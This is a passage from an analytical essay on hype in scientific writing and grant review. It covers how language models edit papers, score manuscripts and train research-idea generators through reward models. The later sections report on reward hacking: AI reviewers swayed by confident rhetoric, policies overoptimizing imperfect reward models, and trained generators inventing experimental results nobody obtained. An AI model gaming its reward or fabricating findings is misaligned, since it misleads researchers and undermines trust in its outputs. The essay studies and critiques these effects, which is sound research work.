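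In a later simulation, *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) found that funders could slow the decline in methods with modified lotteries, which choose winners at random from the applications that pass a quality check. An applicant who clearly passes the check gains nothing by exaggerating further, but one near the threshold still gains unless reviewers look at the methods and ignore the sales pitch.

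## Language models as writers and reviewers of papers

Language models can also spread promotional habits. Many thousands of authors ask a language model to tidy their paragraphs, and they get the model's style along with the corrections. Some reviewers use the same models to write their reports, so a paper polished by a model may also be reviewed by one.

Even light editing can change what a text claims. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, took 86 essays about self-driving cars written by students in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They gave three language models the same expert feedback the students had received and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students made small changes in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction and altered their meaning, even when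 asked only to correct grammar. The models also roughly doubled the amount of positive and negative language.

Models can also make arguments less bold. In a separate experiment with 100 people, heavy use of a model raised the share of essays that took no side by nearly 70%. These essays are weak evidence about scientific papers, but they suggest that authors who use models can end up making claims they didn't choose.

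### How many papers show signs of a model

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delves", so researchers can use those words to estimate how many authors had a model's help. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) searched 14 million PubMed abstracts for words that had suddenly become common, and estimated that authors had used a model on at least 10% of the abstracts from 2024.

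Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the method and applied it to the full text of 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers. They estimated that 77% of papers from 2025, and 89% of those from December, show signs of a model's help.

Their calculation starts from a single word. Suppose a share p of papers written without a model contain the word, and a share r of papers written with one do. If authors used a model on a share β of all papers, the share containing the word is

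q = (1 − β)p + βr

which rearranges to β = (q − p)/(r − p). Anyone can count q. To estimate p, Holzwarth and colleagues fitted a straight line to the word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it. Nobody can observe r, but it can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (q − p)/(1 − p). The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33%, so authors had used a model on at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of them.

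Counting a single word gives a low figure because many papers written with a model don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that contain at least one word from a larger set, drawn from 379 words that models favour. A larger set brings r closer to 1 and the minimum closer to the truth, but it also brings p closer to 1, and the estimate then depends on the few papers that contain none of the words. The team tried 19 sets, discarded those with too much statistical error, and kept the one that gave the highest minimum.

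The risk of relying on so few papers is clearest in their comparison of countries, which used the same 251 words throughout. At least one of these words appeared in 83% of papers from 2022 and 95% of papers from 2025. Their straight line implies that about 16% of papers would have lacked all the words in 2025 if nobody had used a model. Only 5% did, so the estimate is 1 − 5/16, or about 69% (they report 68%). If human writers had picked up some of the words by then, so that only 10% of papers would have lacked them all without models, the estimate would fall to 50%.

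Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They cite evidence that people have begun to use words that models overuse in their own speech, and that writers avoid the best-known of these words. Their simulation recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but it assumed that p was known. The best support for the estimate is a publisher's survey from mid-2025, in which more than 70% of respondents said they used models to help with writing.

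The 89% also counts any paper in which a model changed some of the text, including by translation or light editing. In random passages of 255 words, the estimates for December 2025 were 68% for discussion sections, 67% for abstracts and 32% for methods. Model use is therefore most common in the parts of a paper where authors interpret their results. Boutron and colleagues found more spin in conclusions than in results, years before these tools existed.

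Authors who write in a second language probably gain the most from language models. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 37% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are native English speakers had a model's help, compared with 72% of papers from other countries.

### Model words and promotional words

Kobak's list of 379 words contains "these" and "potential", so a rise in model words isn't necessarily a rise in hype. Cunningham and colleagues measured both model words and hype in their sample of 17 million abstracts. To find the model words, they compared abstracts written by people with versions written by a model and kept the 300 words the model overused most. The top ten were "delve", "underscores", "intricacies", "groundbreaking", "scrutinizing", "meticulous", "realm", "showcases", "prowess" and "signifies".

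"Groundbreaking" is also on the NIH hype list, which contains only adjectives and so excludes most of the others. But "underscores" and "showcases" strengthen a claim much as boosters do, and "prowess" is praise. A count of promotional adjectives will therefore miss some of the promotion that models add.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the faster rise in promotional adjectives after 2022 coincided with signs of language model use, which were especially strong in fields such as computer science and engineering. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), promotional words in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. The rate rose far more slowly in preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from outside machine learning, and the gap widened faster after 2022.

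This is consistent with writing assistants amplifying hype, but machine learning also became much more crowded and commercial in those years, and that competition could have had the same effect. NeurIPS abstracts were becoming more promotional well before ChatGPT.

The change in style goes beyond particular words. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) covers more than 600,000 preprint abstracts in computer science, statistics, biology and medicine. After 2022, authors used longer words and their abstracts became harder to read, although translation tools and changing conventions may have contributed.

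### Grant proposals closer to recent winners

Words that language models overuse have also become more common in grant abstracts. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 abstracts of funded grants for 68 such words and phrases. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder. Abstracts and sentences stayed about the same length.

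By 2026 the frequency of these words had fallen well below its peak at NSF and the British funder, but was still rising at NIH. Naser warns against concluding that applicants have stopped using models. Newer models may overuse these words less, and applicants who know that the words suggest model use may delete them. Goodhart's law applies here too, since a word stops being a good sign of model use once writers start avoiding it.

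In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed confidential proposals, including rejected ones, that two large American universities sent to NSF and NIH between 2021 and 2025. They estimated how much of each abstract a model had changed by comparing its words with abstracts from 2021 and with model-rewritten versions of those abstracts. Many of the later abstracts showed almost no sign of model use, and a second group clustered at around 10 to 15%.

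They then measured how distinctive each proposal was. They used a program to turn every abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated each proposal's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. Proposals with more signs of language model use were closer to those earlier grants. Among funded grants, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of model use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH.

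A model might make proposals sound alike without changing the projects. To test this, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite the abstracts from 2021, and their distinctiveness hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the ideas were converging as well as the style. The evidence is reasonable, but it comes from one older model doing one kind of rewriting.

The same increase in model use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher at NIH, but no detectable difference at NSF. Four points would be a lot for an applicant, given how far NIH's success rate has fallen. NIH projects with more signs of model use also produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but not detectably more highly cited ones.

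Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same scientist, so talented applicants who always use a model can't explain the result. But they describe the results as correlations, because a scientist's proposals also differ in other ways. For example, a scientist might use a model heavily to extend a funded project, where there is plenty of old text to rework, but write a risky new proposal by hand. The extension would be less distinctive, show more signs of model use and perhaps be easier to fund, even if the model didn't improve its chances.

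Models might help applicants by making proposals more conventional, but the evidence is mixed. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave very novel proposals lower scores, which fits this explanation. However, NSF proposals also became less distinctive, with no detectable gain in funding. That doesn't prove there was no gain at NSF, or that the two agencies really differ.

### Polished prose and quality

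If a model can polish any paper, good writing should become a worse guide to good research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), using preprints from three repositories. They measured the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words, and used later publication in a journal or conference as a rough sign of quality.

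Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of language model use, but with a lower chance among papers with such signs. They found the same reversal for promotional language. Results were similar for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024, where they could use reviewers' scores and include rejected papers.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a feature has lost its value as a signal, which is the fourth condition for science to be a precedent. One possible reason, based on the model of exaggeration, is that a writing assistant makes bold wording as easy for authors with weak papers as for those with strong ones. But this would only remove the link between wording and quality. The link reverses only if authors with weaker papers rely on the assistant more.

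The reversal may instead reflect how much a model changed each paper. Models tend to write complex prose, so among papers with signs of model use, the most complex may be those the model changed the most. The finding would then be that heavily machine-written papers do worse, perhaps because their authors put less into the research, or because reviewers recognise the style and dislike it. Publication also depends on evaluators' judgement, so it can't show that the papers had less merit. The data end in June 2024, which gave the newest preprints very little time to get through review.

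Kusumegi and colleagues also reported that scientists who started using a language model posted 36 to 60% more preprints, depending on the repository. This finding is in doubt because they dated each scientist's adoption from the first paper that showed signs of model use. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) argues that this rule would create an apparent gain even if using a model had no effect on output.

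This can happen with a hypothetical author who posts either no papers or two each month, with equal chance, so she averages one. A faulty detector flags half of all papers at random. In the months before her first flagged paper she averages only 0.4 papers, because she posted nothing in most of them. Afterwards she averages one again, so her output seems to have more than doubled.

The comment found similar false gains in the real data when flagging papers at random or using only papers from before ChatGPT. This criticism concerns the productivity gain and doesn't directly affect the finding about prose and quality.

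### Reviews that models write

Models also write reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis which found that language models had generated or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, which would be about 16,000 reviews. These reviews scored papers about one point higher on average than reviews by people, and put less weight on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability.

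Reviewers chose whether to use a model, so some of the extra point may come from differences between those who did and those who didn't. Either way, a point matters when most submissions are close to the borderline, and authors can't control which kind of review they get.

### Six kinds of rhetoric

Experiments in which evaluators read plainer and bolder versions of the same work are missing for human grant reviewers but easy to run on models. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. They had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrite each paper while keeping its methods and results. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and rewrites, 4,200 manuscripts in total, from 1 to 10.

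Li and colleagues varied six kinds of rhetoric, each in a positive and a negative direction. The table gives the average change in score compared with the original paper.

| Kind of rhetoric | What differed between versions | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | Emphasis on the reported comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Novelty stance | Assertive or cautious claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
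| Scope framing | Broad or narrow description of where the results apply | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Contribution salience | How prominently the paper lists its contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical register | Formal or plain technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Linguistic complexity | Sophisticated or simple vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Evidence framing made the largest difference, about 0.6 points between its two versions, and novelty stance made a slightly smaller one. The positive version of evidence framing was 13 percentage points more likely than the negative one to score 6 or more. For novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered scores about twice as much as bold wording raised them.

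Li and colleagues found that complex vocabulary made almost no difference to ratings, although it is one of the main things that writing assistants seem to have changed in scientific prose. Kousha and Thelwall had earlier found that longer papers and those with more complex language tended to get higher ratings from ChatGPT in many fields. But they compared different papers, and the better ones may just have had more complex language. Li and colleagues' test is stronger because they compared versions of the same paper.

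Papers with low first scores tended to score higher after rewriting, and those with high first scores tended to score lower. Positive evidence framing added 1.05 points to papers that had first scored 1 to 3 and took 0.19 from those that had scored 8 to 10. Chance probably explains most of this pattern, so it is weak evidence that rhetoric helps weak papers and hurts strong ones. A paper with an unusually high score has probably been lucky, so its next score will tend to be lower even if the text stays the same, and the reverse is true of a paper with an unusually low score.

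Two details support this explanation. First, the scores often moved the same way after positive and negative rewriting. For example, when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, papers that GPT-5 mini had first scored at 8 or more lost about 0.8 points in their positive versions and 1.2 in their negative ones. Second, the pattern disappeared when Li and colleagues grouped the papers by human ratings, which aren't affected by chance errors in the AI reviewer's scores.

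Stricter instructions did not solve the problem. In a second set of trials, Li and colleagues told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the score gap between the two versions of evidence framing widened from 0.46 points under the standard instructions to 0.72.

Combining all six positive changes raised scores by 0.38 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but by 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. Repeated rewriting added less each time. Claude Sonnet 5 often scored even the positive versions below the originals.

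Some of the effect of evidence framing may be legitimate. The rewriting models could change captions, tables and the discussion of results, and the automatic checks covered only things like citations, equations and labels. Pointing out the important comparison may help a reviewer understand the evidence, and NeurIPS counts clarity as a merit. That defence is weaker for novelty stance, where a paper lost points for describing the same contribution more cautiously. Scores for soundness and contribution also changed more than the score for presentation.

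### Rewards for confidence or penalties for caution

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Style Over Substance?* on 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a more confident and a more cautious style, keeping the results the same. All six AI reviewers scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious one higher for 6%, with the rest tied.

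Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers "systematically reward confident rhetoric", but their comparison of confident and cautious versions of papers mostly shows what happens to a paper full of hedges. The original papers had 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words. The confident versions differed only slightly, with 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters, but the cautious versions had 13.6 hedges. In a 5,000-word paper, that is an increase from about 8 hedges to 68.

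Their comparison with the original papers points the same way. The table shows average scores.

| AI reviewer | Original | Confident version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

Of the six models, only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, by about a tenth of a point. All six scored the cautious versions significantly lower. On average, the confident versions scored 0.10 points below the originals and the cautious ones 0.50 below, so the gap between the two comes entirely from the penalty for caution.

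This comparison is imperfect because Claude Opus 5 had instructions to remove mentions of the appendix, which the original papers presumably kept. A reviewer might give credit for details that an appendix seems to contain, so removing these mentions could make the confident versions look slightly worse than they should, but it affects the cautious versions equally.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also changed hedges and boosters separately, using three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores with all three. Removing most of the added boosters made a difference only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding boosters to the cautious versions also lowered scores with all three. A program made these edits using word lists and simple rules, so some sentences may have read awkwardly, and a clumsy mixture of "may" and "clearly" could lower scores by itself.

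Human authors often hedge when their evidence is weak, so an AI reviewer isn't necessarily wrong to give a hedged claim a lower score. But the evidence in these papers was the same in every version, and the reviewers gave the cautious versions lower marks for soundness, significance and evidence, as well as overall.

If hedges lower scores, authors gain by removing them, but the typical paper in this sample had few left to remove. A reward for boosters would instead let authors keep gaining by adding more. The penalty for hedges falls on authors who carefully state what their results don't show. NIH applicants also came to hedge less over the decades.

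The penalty for cautious wording is also moderate compared with the noise in these scores. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had models review the same paper repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for four of the six models and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found no significant difference in overall scores between versions written in the style of native and non-native English speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted one version and rejected the other for 16% of papers, favouring each style about equally often. Its decisions differed between the confident and cautious versions for 24% of papers, and nearly all of these favoured the confident one.

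A model can agree with human reviewers and still be biased against caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer to the average human score than a typical human reviewer's were, though a reviewer who gives every paper a middling score will also do well on that measure. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it scored the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It therefore recognised some of the merit that human reviewers see, but its scores still fell when the same paper was made more cautious.

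Neither experiment gave the rewritten papers to human reviewers, so neither can show whether the models penalise caution more than people do. The SPIIN trial comes closest, but it tested spin on clinicians rather than reviewers.

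## Training idea generators on expert judgement

The AI reviewers in these experiments scored papers that people had already written. Developers can also use a model of expert judgement as a reward model to train a system that proposes research, so that each score changes what the system proposes next. Several research groups have built such generators, which differ in whose judgement the reward model predicts, what text it is given, and what else counts towards the reward.

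### Fitting the reward model

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained idea generators to suit individual researchers. They collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models each write one idea per request. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) rated the same ideas for qualities such as novelty and feasibility.

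Gu and colleagues then fitted a separate reward model to each rater. Each one began as an ordinary language model with a new final layer that outputs scores instead of text. For every request, a formula turns the rater's scores into target shares:

p_j = exp(y_j / T) / Σ exp(y_k / T)

Here y_j is the rating of idea j, and T, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the shares favour the top idea. If a researcher rates five ideas 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1, the targets are about 85%, 12%, 1.6%, 1.6% and 0.2%. The reward model's scores go through the same formula, and training adjusts the model until its shares are close to the researcher's. A smaller term also pulls its scores towards the actual ratings.

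The finished model ranked pairs of ideas in the same order as one PhD researcher 77% of the time and the other 80% of the time, counting only pairs the researcher had rated differently. Guessing would give 50%. These figures are slightly inflated because Gu and colleagues used the same 80 requests to choose the best version of each model.

A reward model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings also ordered about 75% of a second researcher's pairs correctly, so most of what it learned was taste that the two shared. The model trained on Haiku's ratings ordered only 54% and 46% of the same two researchers' pairs correctly. At least for these two, Haiku's preferences were a poor substitute for a person's.

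### Training the policy

Gu and colleagues next froze each reward model, so that nothing in it could change, and trained a small language model as the policy. The training repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes eight ideas for one request.
2. Another model rewrites each idea in plain language, with instructions to remove hype and leave the scientific content alone. Gu and colleagues call this *neutral rewriting*.
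3. The reward model scores the rewritten ideas. A separate model, the quality judge, marks the original versions from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence.
4. The training algorithm compares each idea's reward with the average of the eight, and adjusts the policy to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The reward is the reward model's score minus the penalties. Each quality mark s subtracts (4 − s)/4 points. Ideas longer than 2,000 characters lose up to two more points, and so do ideas in the wrong format. Suppose the reward model gives a 2,600-character idea 4.8, and the quality judge gives it marks of 3, 3, 4, 2 and 3. The quality penalties total 1.25 and the length penalty is 0.6, which leaves a reward of 2.95.

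Only differences in reward within the group matter. If four ideas receive rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4, the algorithm subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Rewards of 102, 103, 103 and 104 would give the same result. No score is therefore ever good enough, since some of the policy's ideas will always beat others.

### What the reward models have to go on

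Some reward models are given much less information than the experts they imitate. *AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024 to predict a submission's average reviewer rating from its abstract alone. On 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, the model separated ratings above 5.5 from the rest with 72% accuracy, compared with 65% for three researchers with reviewing experience. With only 100 submissions, chance could easily produce a gap of seven points.

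Authors promote their work in the abstract, and Boutron and colleagues often found spin there. ICLR's reviewers could check an abstract against the rest of the paper, but this reward model can't. The rating it predicts depends partly on experiments it has no information about, so any wording common in good papers will help its predictions.

Training an idea generator on expert ratings can inflate its wording even if reviewers don't reward wording. Like the regressions on grant proposals, the reward model estimates w + b, where w is the reward for wording and b is the effect of any unmeasured merit that comes with it. This is harmless for a model that only has to predict ratings, because if confident abstracts tend to come from better papers, predicting higher ratings for them will be right on average. But a policy can write confidently without doing better research and still receive w + b.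 If human reviewers gave wording no weight, a human author would gain nothing by adding praise, but the policy would still gain b.

Yu and colleagues used their reward model to discard ideas before their system spent time writing and running code for them, not to train a policy. In a test on packing circles into a square, it discarded 151 ideas, of which 108 would have failed to run and 43 would have worked. They regard this 71.5% accuracy as a success. But they also report that 28.9% of the ideas their system ran on this problem worked, which is almost the same as the 28.5% of discarded ideas that would have worked. If the 28.9% covers only ideas that passed the filter, as their wording suggests, the filter did no better than discarding ideas at random. If it is a share of all ideas, including the discarded ones, about 46% of those that passed worked, and the filter helped.

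The final test in AlphaResearch was a program that measured the circles, so wording could not affect the result. Yu and colleagues warn that review scores measure how reviewers see an idea at the time, which may differ from how useful it turns out to be.

### Citations as the judge

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of ratings. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and year, and trained models to predict from the titles, abstracts and publication dates which paper had more citations. The model they later used as the reward was right on 77% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 58% before training. An answer counted as right only if the model chose correctly with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Given one ICLR submission with high ratings and one with low ratings, the model also picked the higher-rated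 one 79% of the time.

Tong and colleagues then trained a policy to propose follow-up ideas for 4,000 highly cited papers. For each paper, the policy wrote eight titles and abstracts, and the reward model compared every pair. An idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. The average reward is therefore always one half, so one idea's reward can rise only if another's falls, as in a conference with a fixed number of places.

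Three other language models voted on which ideas would attract more citations. They preferred the larger trained policy to its untrained version for 81.5% of 200 test papers. But when Tong and colleagues trained the same policy with an ordinary language model as the judge, one not trained on citations, it still won 73.0% of comparisons. That is nearly three quarters of the gain over an even split. The policy may mostly have learned to write abstracts that language models rate highly, and language models also did the final judging. Since rhetoric affects AI reviewers' judgements, this evaluation can't separate better ideas from better-presented ones.

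Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, criticised this approach because abstracts contain surface cues, such as the phrasing of results or the popularity of the topic. They had a language model extract the research goal and main idea, but not the results, from about 100,000 computer science papers. Their reward model sorts ideas into five levels by predicted citations per year. It chose the correct level 48% of the time and was within one level 91% of the time, while GPT-5 without special training chose the correct level 28% of the time.

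Kale and colleagues split the papers in half, fitted the reward model to one half and trained the policy on the other, so that the policy could not benefit from ideas the reward model had memorised. Training raised the share of ideas rated "impactful" by a majority of three language models from 31% to 52%. All three models rated the ideas higher after training, but GPT-4.1 approved 82% of the trained policy's ideas and GPT-5.1 only 20%.

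Papers on popular topics keep their advantage even when results are removed. Kale and colleagues adjusted citations for a paper's age but used the same citation thresholds across computer science, so a paper in a crowded area tends to get a higher level than an equally good one in a small area. Tong and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing papers from the same field.

| System | What the reward model receives | What it predicts | Use |
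|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Abstract | Average ICLR rating | Discards weak ideas |
| Tong and colleagues | Two titles and abstracts | Which has more citations | Trains a policy |
| Kale and colleagues | Research goal and idea, without results | Level of citations per year | Trains a policy |
| Gu and colleagues | Request and neutrally rewritten idea | One researcher's rating | Trains a policy |

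Gu and colleagues' reward models for the three language-model raters also received a literature review. Other developers have trained systems to write whole papers. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes CycleResearcher, which learned to write manuscripts using scores from a model that imitates human reviewers. Its task is closest to that of a human author facing peer review.

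### Results of experiments that nobody ran

Tong and colleagues printed three pairs of abstracts, one in each pair from before training and one from after. All six report results, although nobody had run the experiments. One abstract from after training describes MarketFlow, a system for reasoning about financial markets, as outperforming rival systems at lower cost. A scientist who submitted that abstract would be inventing data.

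Training didn't create this habit, since the untrained policy had it too. The instructions asked for an abstract like that of a typical academic paper, and those usually report results. But the reward didn't discourage the habit, and one of the judges preferred a trained proposal partly because it was "better-branded".

In an example from Kale and colleagues, the models were asked for ways to stop people from fooling face recognition with photographs or masks. The untrained model described a design and mentioned no results, while the trained one claimed "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets". The reward model was trained on descriptions that were supposed to exclude results, but its score was the policy's only reward, and there was no penalty for invented findings.

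Gu and colleagues controlled promotional wording most carefully, but they did not report how often it appeared before and after training. In the examples from Tong and colleagues, five common adjectives from the NIH hype list ("novel", "critical", "key", "robust" and "scalable") occur nine times in total in the three earlier abstracts and nine times in the three later ones. This rough count can't rule out an increase, because it covers only three chosen examples. Anyone with the ideas that these policies wrote for their test requests could search them for all 139 adjectives on the list in an afternoon.

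### Which of TIGER's results differ from chance

Training raised the frozen reward models' average scores in all three cases that Gu and colleagues reported, from 4.00 to 4.57 for Terra's policy, from 3.64 to 4.77 for Haiku's and from 3.75 to 4.85 for Gemini's. These gains show only that each policy learned to produce ideas that its reward model scores highly, so Gu and colleagues also asked each rater to choose between ideas from its own policy and ideas from GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model.

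They also removed parts of the system one at a time and had Terra compare each reduced version's results with those of the full version. The last column below gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two sides were equally good.

| Comparison | Judge | Wins for the full system | Wins for the other side | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | PhD researcher 1 | 19 | 11 | 20% |
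| GPT-4.1 | PhD researcher 2 | 17 | 13 | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | Terra | 46 | 30 | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini | 52 | 24 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Haiku | 43 | 33 | 30% |
| No neutral rewriting | Terra | 45 | 31 | 14% |
| No reward model | Terra | 51 | 25 | 0.4% |
| No quality judge | Terra | 69 | 7 | Under 0.0001% |

Neither person's choices differ clearly from chance. Their combined total was 36 wins out of 60, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time if the two sides were equal. The results are compatible with a real preference of around 60%, but 30 comparisons per person can't establish one. Haiku's reward model recorded the largest rise in score, yet Haiku was the language model that least often preferred its policy to GPT-4.1. This comparison covers only three language models, but it illustrates that a higher reward model score need not mean the judge prefers the policy's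 output more often.

The clearest result came from removing the quality judge, so that the policy was trained only to raise Terra's predicted rating and to satisfy the format and length rules. Terra preferred the full system's ideas to this reduced version's in 69 of 76 comparisons, even though the reward model was meant to predict Terra's preferences. This doesn't prove that the reward model made the ideas worse than they were before training, because Gu and colleagues did not compare the reduced version with the untrained policy.

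In another comparison, the untrained policy wrote eight ideas and Terra's reward model picked the best. The full system beat the chosen idea 60 to 16, the same margin by which it beat a single untrained idea. The reward model apparently helped little in choosing among the untrained policy's ideas, although removing it from training made the results worse.

The neutral rewriting result has another weakness. According to the appendix, Terra, the judge, received neutral rewrites of both ideas in these comparisons. If the policy trained without rewriting had learned to write hype, the rewriter would have removed it before Terra chose. The 45 to 31 split therefore tests whether neutral rewriting during training led to better ideas, but it can't show whether it kept the policy's own prose modest.

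### When a higher score means worse ideas

A mild form of the problem appears whenever somebody picks the best of several ideas by an imperfect score. Suppose an idea's true merit and the reward model's error are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring idea out of eight will score about 2.0 points above average, but only 1.0 of those points will come from merit. This is the winner's curse again, though the chosen idea is still better than average.

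Quality can fall outright when training moves the policy towards ideas unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the model's predictions are little more than guesses. Gu and colleagues cite the best-known measurement of this, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, first released in 2022). Having people judge the output at every stage would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

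They found that the gain in the gold score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Larger α means that training helps more, and larger β means that the reward model's errors catch up sooner.

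The peak is where the slope, α − β − β ln d, equals zero, so d = exp(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = e, or about 2.7.

| Distance d | True gain R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

At 7.4 the policy is no better than it was at the start, and beyond that it is worse. Developers who can see only the small reward model's score may have no warning, because that score can keep rising after the true gain has peaked.

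The formula describes language models judged by another language model in 2022, so its constants can't be applied to research ideas in 2026. Later researchers tried to reduce the problem by combining several reward models, since one may be right where another is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the exploitation of reward models.

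Many training methods penalise a policy for moving far from its starting point, which limits the distance d. Kale and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.01 and Tong and colleagues to 0.001. Gu and colleagues set it to zero, so TIGER relied on its quality judge and rewriting instead. Finding out whether any of these policies had passed its peak would require human ratings of ideas from several stages of training, but Gu and colleagues collected human choices only for the finished policies.

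### Scientists and generators under the same pressure

Scientists' readers can learn to discount exaggeration, and Stavrova and colleagues suspected that researchers had begun to do so. A frozen reward model keeps the standards of its training data however much the policy's writing changes, so the same praise can earn points throughout training. Developers could collect new ratings of the policy's output and refit the reward model so that it also learns to discount exaggeration. Gu and colleagues designed their method to avoid collecting new ratings because researchers' time is scarce.

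Scientists also risk their reputations when they exaggerate, because a reviewer may check a bold claim and colleagues remember whose results didn't hold up. A policy has no career, so it faces only the penalties developers write into its reward. In TIGER, the quality judge subtracts at most one point for invented findings. During training, the reward model's average score for Haiku's policy rose by 1.13 points. If a false claim remained after the neutral rewriting and raised the reward model's score by more than a point, it would still increase the total of those two terms.

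Scientists who promise too much in a grant application may have to spend the next four years trying to deliver it. The generators only propose ideas, and their training does not penalise ideas that would fail in the laboratory. This removes a restraint on exaggeration, but also a reason for caution. Their ideas could therefore be bolder than a scientist's if the evaluators whose judgements determine the reward like bold ideas. However, the panel that Boudreau and colleagues studied gave the most novel proposals lower scores, and a generator trained on such scores would learn to stay close to familiar work, even with no penalty for failure in the laboratory.

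Generators also get far more attempts than scientists do. Tong and colleagues' policy generated eight ideas for each of 4,000 papers, so it received 32,000 rewards in one pass through the data. Even the HHMI scientists averaged only 29 papers in five years. Scientists get slow, noisy and often contradictory feedback on each paper, so they struggle to learn which words helped. A policy gets consistent feedback thousands of times, so it can learn to exploit a preference in the reward too slight for any author to notice, such as a difference of one promotional word per proposal.

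This makes the process fast. Promotional wording in NIH abstracts took about 35 years to double, which gave linguists time to count the words and journals time to restrict them. A policy can change as much in a single training run. The speed also helps developers, who can remove one part of the reward, retrain and compare the results, which nobody can do with past grant review.

Neutral rewriting, which human review has mostly lacked, makes P in the formula S = M + wP + e nearly equal for every idea, so w hardly affects how they compare. All eight ideas go through the same rewriter, so a reward model that scores cautious wording lower should penalise them about equally. A funder could rewrite applications in the same way before its reviewers read them. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to check how well the rewriter preserves the content. If it made a vague plan sound concrete,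 the idea would seem better than it is.

The rewriter can change "revolutionary" to "new", but it is instructed not to change the idea. If evaluators favour fashionable subjects, technical-sounding methods or modest twists on last year's successes, the policy can still score higher by proposing them. One judge's explanation for preferring MarketFlow mentioned the proposal's "alignment with current research trends", which would remain after a neutral rewrite.
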